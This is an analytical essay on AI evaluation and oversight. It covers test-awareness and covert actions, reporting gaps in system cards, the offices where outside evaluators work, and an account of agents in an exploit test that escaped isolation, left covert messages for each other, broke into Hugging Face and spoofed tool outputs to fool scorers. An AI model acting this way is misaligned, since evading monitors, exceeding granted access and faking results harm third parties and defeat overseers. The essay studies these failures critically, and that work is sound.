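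If both rates come from the same tests, the 2.2-point rise in o3's stated awareness can directly account for at most about 2.2 of the 12.6 points by which its covert actions fell. For o4-mini, the limit is about 4.6 of 8.4 points. So most of o3's improvement had another cause, which could be better values or awareness that the model didn't write down.

Results from o3's later training are just as ambiguous. On a test of whether a model falsifies records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of ability training and release, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to tell these two explanations apart. On a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed (62.1% to 58.3%).

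They also warn that training a model against its written reasoning, or against a classifier of its internal activity, may teach it to avoid detection. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the written reasoning, and with monitoring internal use closely enough to find incidents. For this reason, METR found the visible faults of GPT-5.6 Sol reassuring, and said that a future model with far fewer faults could worry it more. This follows from the arithmetic above, since a low rate of detected misbehaviour is reassuring only if the monitor still works. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning, so avoiding this kind of training has not been enough to keep the monitor as effective.

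Turning real failures into tests carries a similar risk. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that developers convert misbehaviour they catch in use into new tests and then improve their models against them, which could favour misbehaviour that nobody catches. OpenAI took this approach in 2026 after incidents led it to pause internal use of a new model. It reported that improving the model's results on these tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. Comparing test results with real use is the right kind of check because it adds a second source of data, but OpenAI collected both sets of data and used its own monitors to determine what counted as unsafe.

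Outsiders have little evidence of how strictly developers separate training from testing. OpenAI disclosed that it used the same kind of automated attacker to both train and test GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, a post that also criticises Anthropic, asks for outside confirmation that Anthropic isn't doing something like "training against alignment evals" again. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research has begun a four-month assessment at OpenAI that will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developer's intentions.

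### Evidence that remains usable

Models' awareness of being tested has undermined capability tests less than tests of behaviour, because a model that succeeds without cheating has the ability whether or not it recognised the test. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model might behave differently outside the test. OpenAI's Dan Selsam has written, according to NPR, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they don't believe anyone is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

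One remedy is to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, describes a way to simulate deployment and estimate, before release, how often a model will misbehave. Models recognised these simulations as tests about as often as they suspected a test in real use, and much less often than they recognised traditional tests. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the older model's real-use rate did in 8 of 11 comparisons. This result is promising but not conclusive, because chance alone would produce one at least as good about 11% of the time.

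A realistic test may also stop working on newer models. According to Infobae, OpenAI says each generation gets better at noticing artificial data or inconsistent replies from simulated tools. Simulations also miss rare events. If a type of misbehaviour never appears in 54,000 simulated tasks, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 (at 95% confidence), which would produce many cases in a widely used product.

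Records from real use avoid an artificial setting. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 coding sessions from a public collection and from the research nonprofit Transluce's own work. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. With so many sessions, chance would shift a 2% rate by only about 0.15 percentage points, so misclassified sessions are probably a larger source of error. Models sometimes suspect a test in real use but rarely mention it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies.

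However, these records only show behaviour after it has occurred. They also cover only the situations that users happened to create, so a model that has never had an opportunity to do something very harmful will have a clean record. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests and monitoring with adversarial audits, in which other AI agents search for failures. According to Infobae, the audits found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. Such audits are better at finding types of failure than at measuring how often they occur.

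Examining a model's internal activity can reveal that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so, and adjusting that activity can sometimes remove the effect on its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They knew what the hidden behaviour was because they had trained the model to have it. Nobody has that knowledge of a commercial model, and only people with access to the model's internals can try the method. OpenAI has given the interpretability company Goodfire this kind of access to monitor training runs. The readings will remain useful as a check only as long as nobody trains the model to change them.

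## What developers publish, and what only they can see

To check how a model behaved in a test, an outsider needs transcripts, full lists of results or readings of the model's internal activity. Developers hold these records and publish only part of them. Some omissions are harmless and would be easy to fix. Others make it impossible to tell whether a company published a fair account or only the results it liked.

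### The settings behind a score

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered public results from leaderboards, testing software and community contributions into one database. It holds 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each result came with the basic settings another tester would need to repeat it.

Only two of these settings apply to an ordinary benchmark. The temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. The maximum number of tokens limits how much the model may write, and a low limit can cut off an answer. For tests in which a model uses tools to work through a task, the researchers also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. They did not ask for random seeds or hardware, so even a complete entry might not allow an exact repeat.

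Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% were missing at least one setting. Both the developer and a third party had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, the third parties filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers filled in 0.0%.

The 0.0% doesn't prove that developers never disclose their settings, because the 180 pairs are a tiny, non-random part of the database. A blank field may mean that the developer published the setting somewhere the database's software did not look, and some reasoning models don't let users choose a temperature. Developers probably leave out the token limit because nobody makes them include it. Secrecy is a poor explanation, since a token limit is not dangerous or private and is hardly a trade secret.

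The missing settings matter more because outsiders rarely run the same test. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. That threshold ignores sampling error, so some of the differences are probably due to chance and others to settings. Readers can't tell which without the settings.

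### What reports on weapons tests leave out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 questions cover the threat the test is relevant to, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's results, a human baseline and the interpretation. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for an honest description of a bad test.

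Three of the standard's authors then applied it to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* reports that 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one card. But OpenAI's best-reported test met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. None of the cards included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a statement of what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong.

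Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. STREAM added published scores from human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though one comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test. Google had reported its scores accurately, but a reader would hardly have guessed from them that the model was performing at expert level.

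In OpenAI's o3 card, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, where the model must find every correct answer. There o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had hidden an increase in a dangerous ability. OpenAI was not ignoring SecureBio's recommendation, because SecureBio published it only after the o3 card came out.

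All three cards are older than STREAM, so this comparison can't show whether developers have improved since. The authors also have an interest in their own standard, but before finalising their assessments they sent them to the companies and considered objections.

### Transparency scores and missing system cards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports an average score of 40, compared with 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

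The drop from 58 to 40 overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the new edition added indicators and companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Scores also depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including OpenAI and Google. The index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The index measures how much a company discloses, so a company with a high score can still publish wrong figures.

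Developers sometimes publish system cards late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card in August. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so failing to publish one can violate state law.

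A model card can also contain little safety information. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models that people can run themselves. They found that 99.6% had a model card but only 75.2% had any safety-specific fields, and many safety sections were general warnings not based on any test. A model's popularity had almost no relationship with how much its card mentioned safety, so user demand does not seem to push developers to write more about safety.

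### Figures that only the company can calculate

An outsider with access to a model could try to repeat a test in its system card, but no outsider can recompute a figure that depends on the company's internal work or its users' private conversations.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic defined "leads", took the records from its own work, and used its own models to do the rating, as the company acknowledges.

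Suppose Claude led 15% of the work, and the rating model recognised 90% of that but also wrongly credited Claude with 15% of the rest. The reported share would be 13.5% plus 12.75%, or about 26%. With the same error rates, the model would have reported about 15% in February even if Claude had led nothing. Anthropic's figure for February was under 1%, so constant error rates can't explain the rise.

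The measured rise could still be too large if the rater makes more mistakes as Claude takes part in more of the work. In February there may have been few tasks where anyone could confuse helping with leading. A change of rating model between the two dates could also exaggerate the rise. Anthropic could test both explanations by having people, preferably outsiders, rate a random sample of tasks from each month without seeing the model's ratings.

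In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it. OpenAI set the definition, ran the measurements and judged that it had met the goal. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Whether such a system counts as an "intern" depends on how much human help is allowed, which a company that sets its own goal can decide.

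Like scores on hacking tests, these figures are both a selling point and a safety concern, so an outsider can't predict whether a biased figure would be too high or too low.

Statistics on harm to users are even harder to check, because the evidence is private. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI stored the conversations, wrote the definitions with advice from clinicians, and ran the detection.

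When a condition is this rare, small detection errors can greatly distort the estimate. If 0.10% of users met the definition and the detector found 80% of them, it would correctly flag 0.08% of users. If it also flagged another 0.07% by mistake, the total would be 0.15%, and nearly half of those flagged would not meet the definition. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the figures significantly. The figures also include people in distress whether or not ChatGPT made them worse. OpenAI has good reason not to publish the conversations, but clinicians bound by confidentiality could re-rate a sample and publish the error rates.

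### Two accounts of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running models on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit known software vulnerabilities. Each agent (a copy of a model working on a long task with tools) was supposed to be isolated from the internet and from the other agents. But they shared a store of software packages called Artifactory, which they used to leave each other messages. They also exploited a flaw in it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

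OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, and METR published its own account the same day. METR's account is based on work that two of its staff and a Redwood Research researcher did at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

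| Point | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | From May 8 to the response in July | Mostly July 7 to 13 |
| Models | Mainly an unreleased research model, plus GPT-5.6 Sol | The same two, at about 95% and 5% of the agents |
| What the agents wanted from Hugging Face | Solutions to their tasks | Mainly clues about how the scorer worked |
| Tampering with records | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see | False tool outputs in places in about 7% of transcripts |
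| Whom they tried to fool | Almost always automated graders | Automated scorers, in every case seen |
| Impossible tasks | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 | The test's creators estimate 30% to 40% |
| Damage | Code run on 41 server workers, four private code repositories downloaded | Outside METR's scope |
| Product safeguards | Would have flagged the dangerous behaviour | Outside METR's scope |

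METR has the better evidence about motive for the days it studied. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken in. The agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task within hours of starting the board, so they had little need for an answer key. They worried that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. METR believes OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

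OpenAI's explanation does have some support. OpenAI reports that on July 8 agents asked on the board for material about the evaluations stored at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's investigation, also described them as looking for answers. The agents' aims may have shifted over the week, or differed from one agent to another. The explanation matters for choosing a remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents trying to understand the scorer.

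The two accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. METR found at least 96 transcripts with clear signs of false tool outputs. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI may have been referring to other logs, or may have meant that no tampering fooled a grader. Neither document resolves the difference, because METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope.

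The figures for impossible tasks also appear to conflict. If 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, at least 269 of the 898 should remain unsolved, yet OpenAI counts only 198 that no model has solved. The creators' estimate may be too high, or OpenAI's scorer may have accepted some flags that agents obtained by unintended routes, which would make impossible tasks look solved.

METR's analysis was independent, but OpenAI supplied the transcripts and had the right to redact the text. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and added a much larger set after METR pointed out gaps in the first. METR then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many of the transcripts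 were incomplete, they recorded only a bit over 90% of what agents did there.

Because the transcripts were so long, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though the model had taken part in the attack. METR found that it made errors and uncritically adopted the agents' point of view, and could not rule out that it lied. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. Only OpenAI vouches for the most reassuring finding, that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the attack.

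OpenAI also published facts that make it look bad and that METR had not been asked to examine. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led responders to agents using Artifactory in this way, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable, and OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Axios covered these missed warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI gained little by making admissions like these, so they deserve more trust than the claims about safeguards.

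Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, told Hugging Face the same day and announced it on July 21. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI found out when it asked for stolen credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. OpenAI took one day to disclose the incident if we count from when it made the connection, 10 days from the start of the break-in, and 24 days from the June alert. A deadline for reporting incidents means little unless the rule also specifies which event the deadline is counted from.

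The timetable was slower for a breach of a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June 2026 and was discovered in August, and the Australian government was notified in September. A late discovery may be unintentional, but whoever discovers a breach controls how long the affected party then waits to hear about it. Until it hears, the affected party has no particular reason to preserve its own logs, which may be the only records the developer doesn't hold.

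### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

An unpublished study can be harder to find than an incident, because no victim notices it. In late 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. WIRED relied on four anonymous people, who said this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team (quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*).

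Tom Cunningham, now a researcher at METR, was one of those who left. In a farewell message, he described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the company's chief economist reports to Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs. The same article mentions Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who left in 2024 over publishing constraints. He complained that too many people reviewed his work for him to publish on all the topics he cared about, but he did not say that OpenAI suppressed bad news.

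OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, and that the team does rigorous work on both the benefits and the disruption AI may bring. The claim about scope doesn't answer the accusation, because a team can widen its scope and still hold back unwelcome results. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a memo from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, telling staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he added that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes and "build the solutions".

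Kwon's position is reasonable for a company but risky for a research team. If OpenAI published bad news only once it had a solution to offer, it would delay bad news but not good news, which would be selective reporting even if everyone involved meant well. There is no proof that OpenAI had such a rule. A list of the studies the team started, with their drafts and the reasons for dropping any of them, would do more to show whether it did than further anonymous testimony.

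### Telling secrecy from selection

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A detailed account of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Conversations with users belong to the users. Competitors could copy a training method from the reasoning in a transcript. For a similar reason, OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from its agents' reasoning, though METR could paraphrase other passages.

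Each of these reasons covers only certain details. Publishing a weapons test's questions and answers could be dangerous, but that doesn't justify leaving out the number of questions or the experts' scores. Privacy is a reason to withhold individual conversations, but not a detector's error rate. Trade secrecy may justify hiding how a company trained a model, but it seldom justifies hiding how often the model failed. When a developer's stated reason doesn't cover what it withheld, the likely explanations are carelessness and selective reporting.

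McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when details are too dangerous to publish, the developer should show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the system card. Readers then don't have to take the developer's word for what is missing. The statement would need to cover how the results were chosen as well as whether each one is accurate, because a developer could still mislead readers by choosing which accurate results to report.

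Selective reporting means publication depends on how the results came out, so the best evidence is a full list of the planned tests, written before anyone knew the results. None of the benchmarks Reuel and colleagues examined had a link to a plan registered in advance. Suppose a developer registered 40 tests, got 20 good results and 20 bad ones, and withheld 10 of them. If publication didn't depend on the results, about five of the withheld results would be bad, and the chance of nine or more being bad would be only about 0.4%.

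Even that would not prove bad faith, because an honest developer would also withhold more of the bad results. When a model does well on a weapons test, the result is bad news and the transcript is more dangerous to publish. A fairer comparison uses results from the same test. If a developer published a set of biology questions in detail when its model failed them, but called them too sensitive to publish once a later model passed, the danger of the questions themselves could not explain the change.

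If there is no register, an outsider can still test for gaps by taking events from a second set of records and looking for them in the developer's files, as METR did when it traced messages back to transcripts. If an evaluator picked 100 events at random from independent logs and found all of them in the developer's files, the share of missing events would probably be below 3% (at 95% confidence). Hugging Face's server logs could be the second set of records for the July breach. For an internal study or a private conversation, the developer usually owns the second set too.

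## Outside evaluators: access, payment and the right to publish

A third-party evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence about it. It can search the developer's files for missing results only if the developer gives it access. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began arranging for embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's. How much the public learns from them depends on terms that the companies largely set.

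### Four conditions for an outside check

Access determines which questions an evaluator can answer. An evaluator with only the finished model can repeat a test from the system card. It needs the company's records to find out whether the company ran other tests and left them out of the card. It needs training data and earlier versions of the model to find out whether training taught the model to evade monitoring.

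Evaluators also need time. OpenAI first gave the three researchers investigating the Hugging Face breach two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 person-days for about 1,300 transcripts, so each researcher would have had to finish about 72 a day to read them all on site. AI agents did much of the reading, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

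Whoever chooses and pays an evaluator can influence the result without making any request. In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully when factories no longer chose or paid them and technicians repeated some of the auditors' readings.

The last condition is control over publication. If a developer can block or edit a report, the public will mostly see findings the developer is willing to release.

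*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), a proposal led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence they can justify. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems with limited access, which is close to the best existing practice. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information and is the proposal's near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 move towards continuous auditing that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. AAL-4 should be strong enough to support an international agreement.

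Resisting deception is the hardest part. METR has acknowledged that its practices in one earlier review would not have held up against a developer that tried to game it. The arrangements of late 2026 give evaluators much more to look at, but evaluators still rely on the developer to tell them which records exist.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices.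 It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights to evaluators at the middle level but receives more information.

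The promise of no veto therefore doesn't cover every evaluator. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and build a working relationship. Inexperience is a better reason to let Anthropic comment on a draft than to let it block the report. An evaluator that hopes to move up a level also has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, because Anthropic decides whether it moves up.

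Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, said that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's position had reportedly softened by October 8. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

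According to the same article, the companies mainly feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have the developer's employees observe the evaluators as they worked, but this would make it hard for staff to speak candidly to an evaluator. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That seems reasonable, though it would make evaluators harder to find in a field with few qualified people.

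### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's earlier terms were stricter. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes the company's contracts with outside testers, which required them to submit any publication for written approval and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the quoted approval clause doesn't limit its reasons for refusing.

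In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. thezvi reproduces OpenAI's description of the work by the first three, and Transluce describes its own work in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring records and staff |
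| Goodfire | Training runs, including unwanted behaviour | The models' internal activity |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed; a second assessment would test the monitors | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests and many earlier transcripts |

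Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports a team of six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the primary audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the role looks much like contract work.

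These terms fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, which was "employee-like access". Transluce states plainly that its own access is not comparable to that. Mother Jones found a footnote in OpenAI's announcement which acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the footnote and the evaluators' own statements support this part of its criticism.)

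OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details. thezvi seems right both to welcome the agreements, because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, and to regard them as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

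Transluce's terms are the most fully documented. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

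The right to report which requests OpenAI refused places little burden on the company and helps readers a great deal. Readers would learn little from three refusals on unrelated subjects, but if OpenAI refused every request for records from one month, they would know to ask about that month, even without seeing the records.

Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the full findings, so it can act on those the public never sees. But because it belongs to the organisation under review, it can't settle disputes independently, as a court or regulator could.

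Another restriction, which may matter more, is that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly copies of an unreleased research model. If Transluce found a similar model deceiving its users, it could tell OpenAI and the committee but not the public. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep unreleased models private, but the rule prevents Transluce from publishing results about the models whose misbehaviour outsiders are least able to observe.

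### Redactions in the first large report

METR had already published findings from a long visit to Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The assessment is still the best available example of what a long visit can produce.

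Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

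Other versions of the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. So even with access to internal data, METR could not rule out that tuning affected the estimate.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace of 1, and 80% of that increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7, less than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. With the upper end of the interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives about 2.4, which is above the threshold.

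METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was similarly mixed. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been harsher about an earlier risk report, judging that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

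These disagreements are evidence that METR can criticise a company that grants it access. But the November report is hard for anyone else to check, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and increase the risk. This reason is better than most because it applies to the kind of information Anthropic withheld. But readers need the same information to judge whether METR's estimate is right, and METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations. A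 second evaluator could examine the unredacted evidence and state whether it agrees with METR, without revealing that evidence to competitors.

### Employees who speak to evaluators

Employees can tell an evaluator things that aren't in the documents, such as which document to ask for or which reassuring chart no one on the team believes. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She complained that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

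Apollo Research can have substantive conversations with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they have to involve OpenAI first. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

Under a further rule, Apollo can't publish information an employee gives it in these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo found a matching gap in the system's logs, it could report the gap without an attestation. If it had no access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish that fact and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

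The rule has a legitimate purpose, since employees can be mistaken and a company shouldn't have to answer for every rumour in an official report. But the company also learns from a request for attestation that somebody talked. If only three people on the approved list knew about the monitoring gap, managers could easily guess who. In its October proposal for embedded work, METR asks developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would reduce this risk.

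OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, two of them involved in the Hugging Face investigation, makes the risk less hypothetical. A dismissal doesn't by itself show that a company punished candour, because companies also dismiss people for misconduct and for reasons unrelated to their safety work. But other employees may not know the reason. If they think candour might have contributed, they have a reason to say less to evaluators, even if OpenAI acted properly. Evaluators would then hear fewer complaints and could wrongly conclude that there were fewer problems.

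The law gives these employees only partial protection. California's SB 53 protects staff with safety responsibilities who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators. A developer would fill part of this gap by promising, in its agreement with the evaluator, not to retaliate against employees who speak to the evaluator in good faith.

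### Small teams and rare failures

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people who must both read a company's internal documents and design their own tests will leave much of the material unread.

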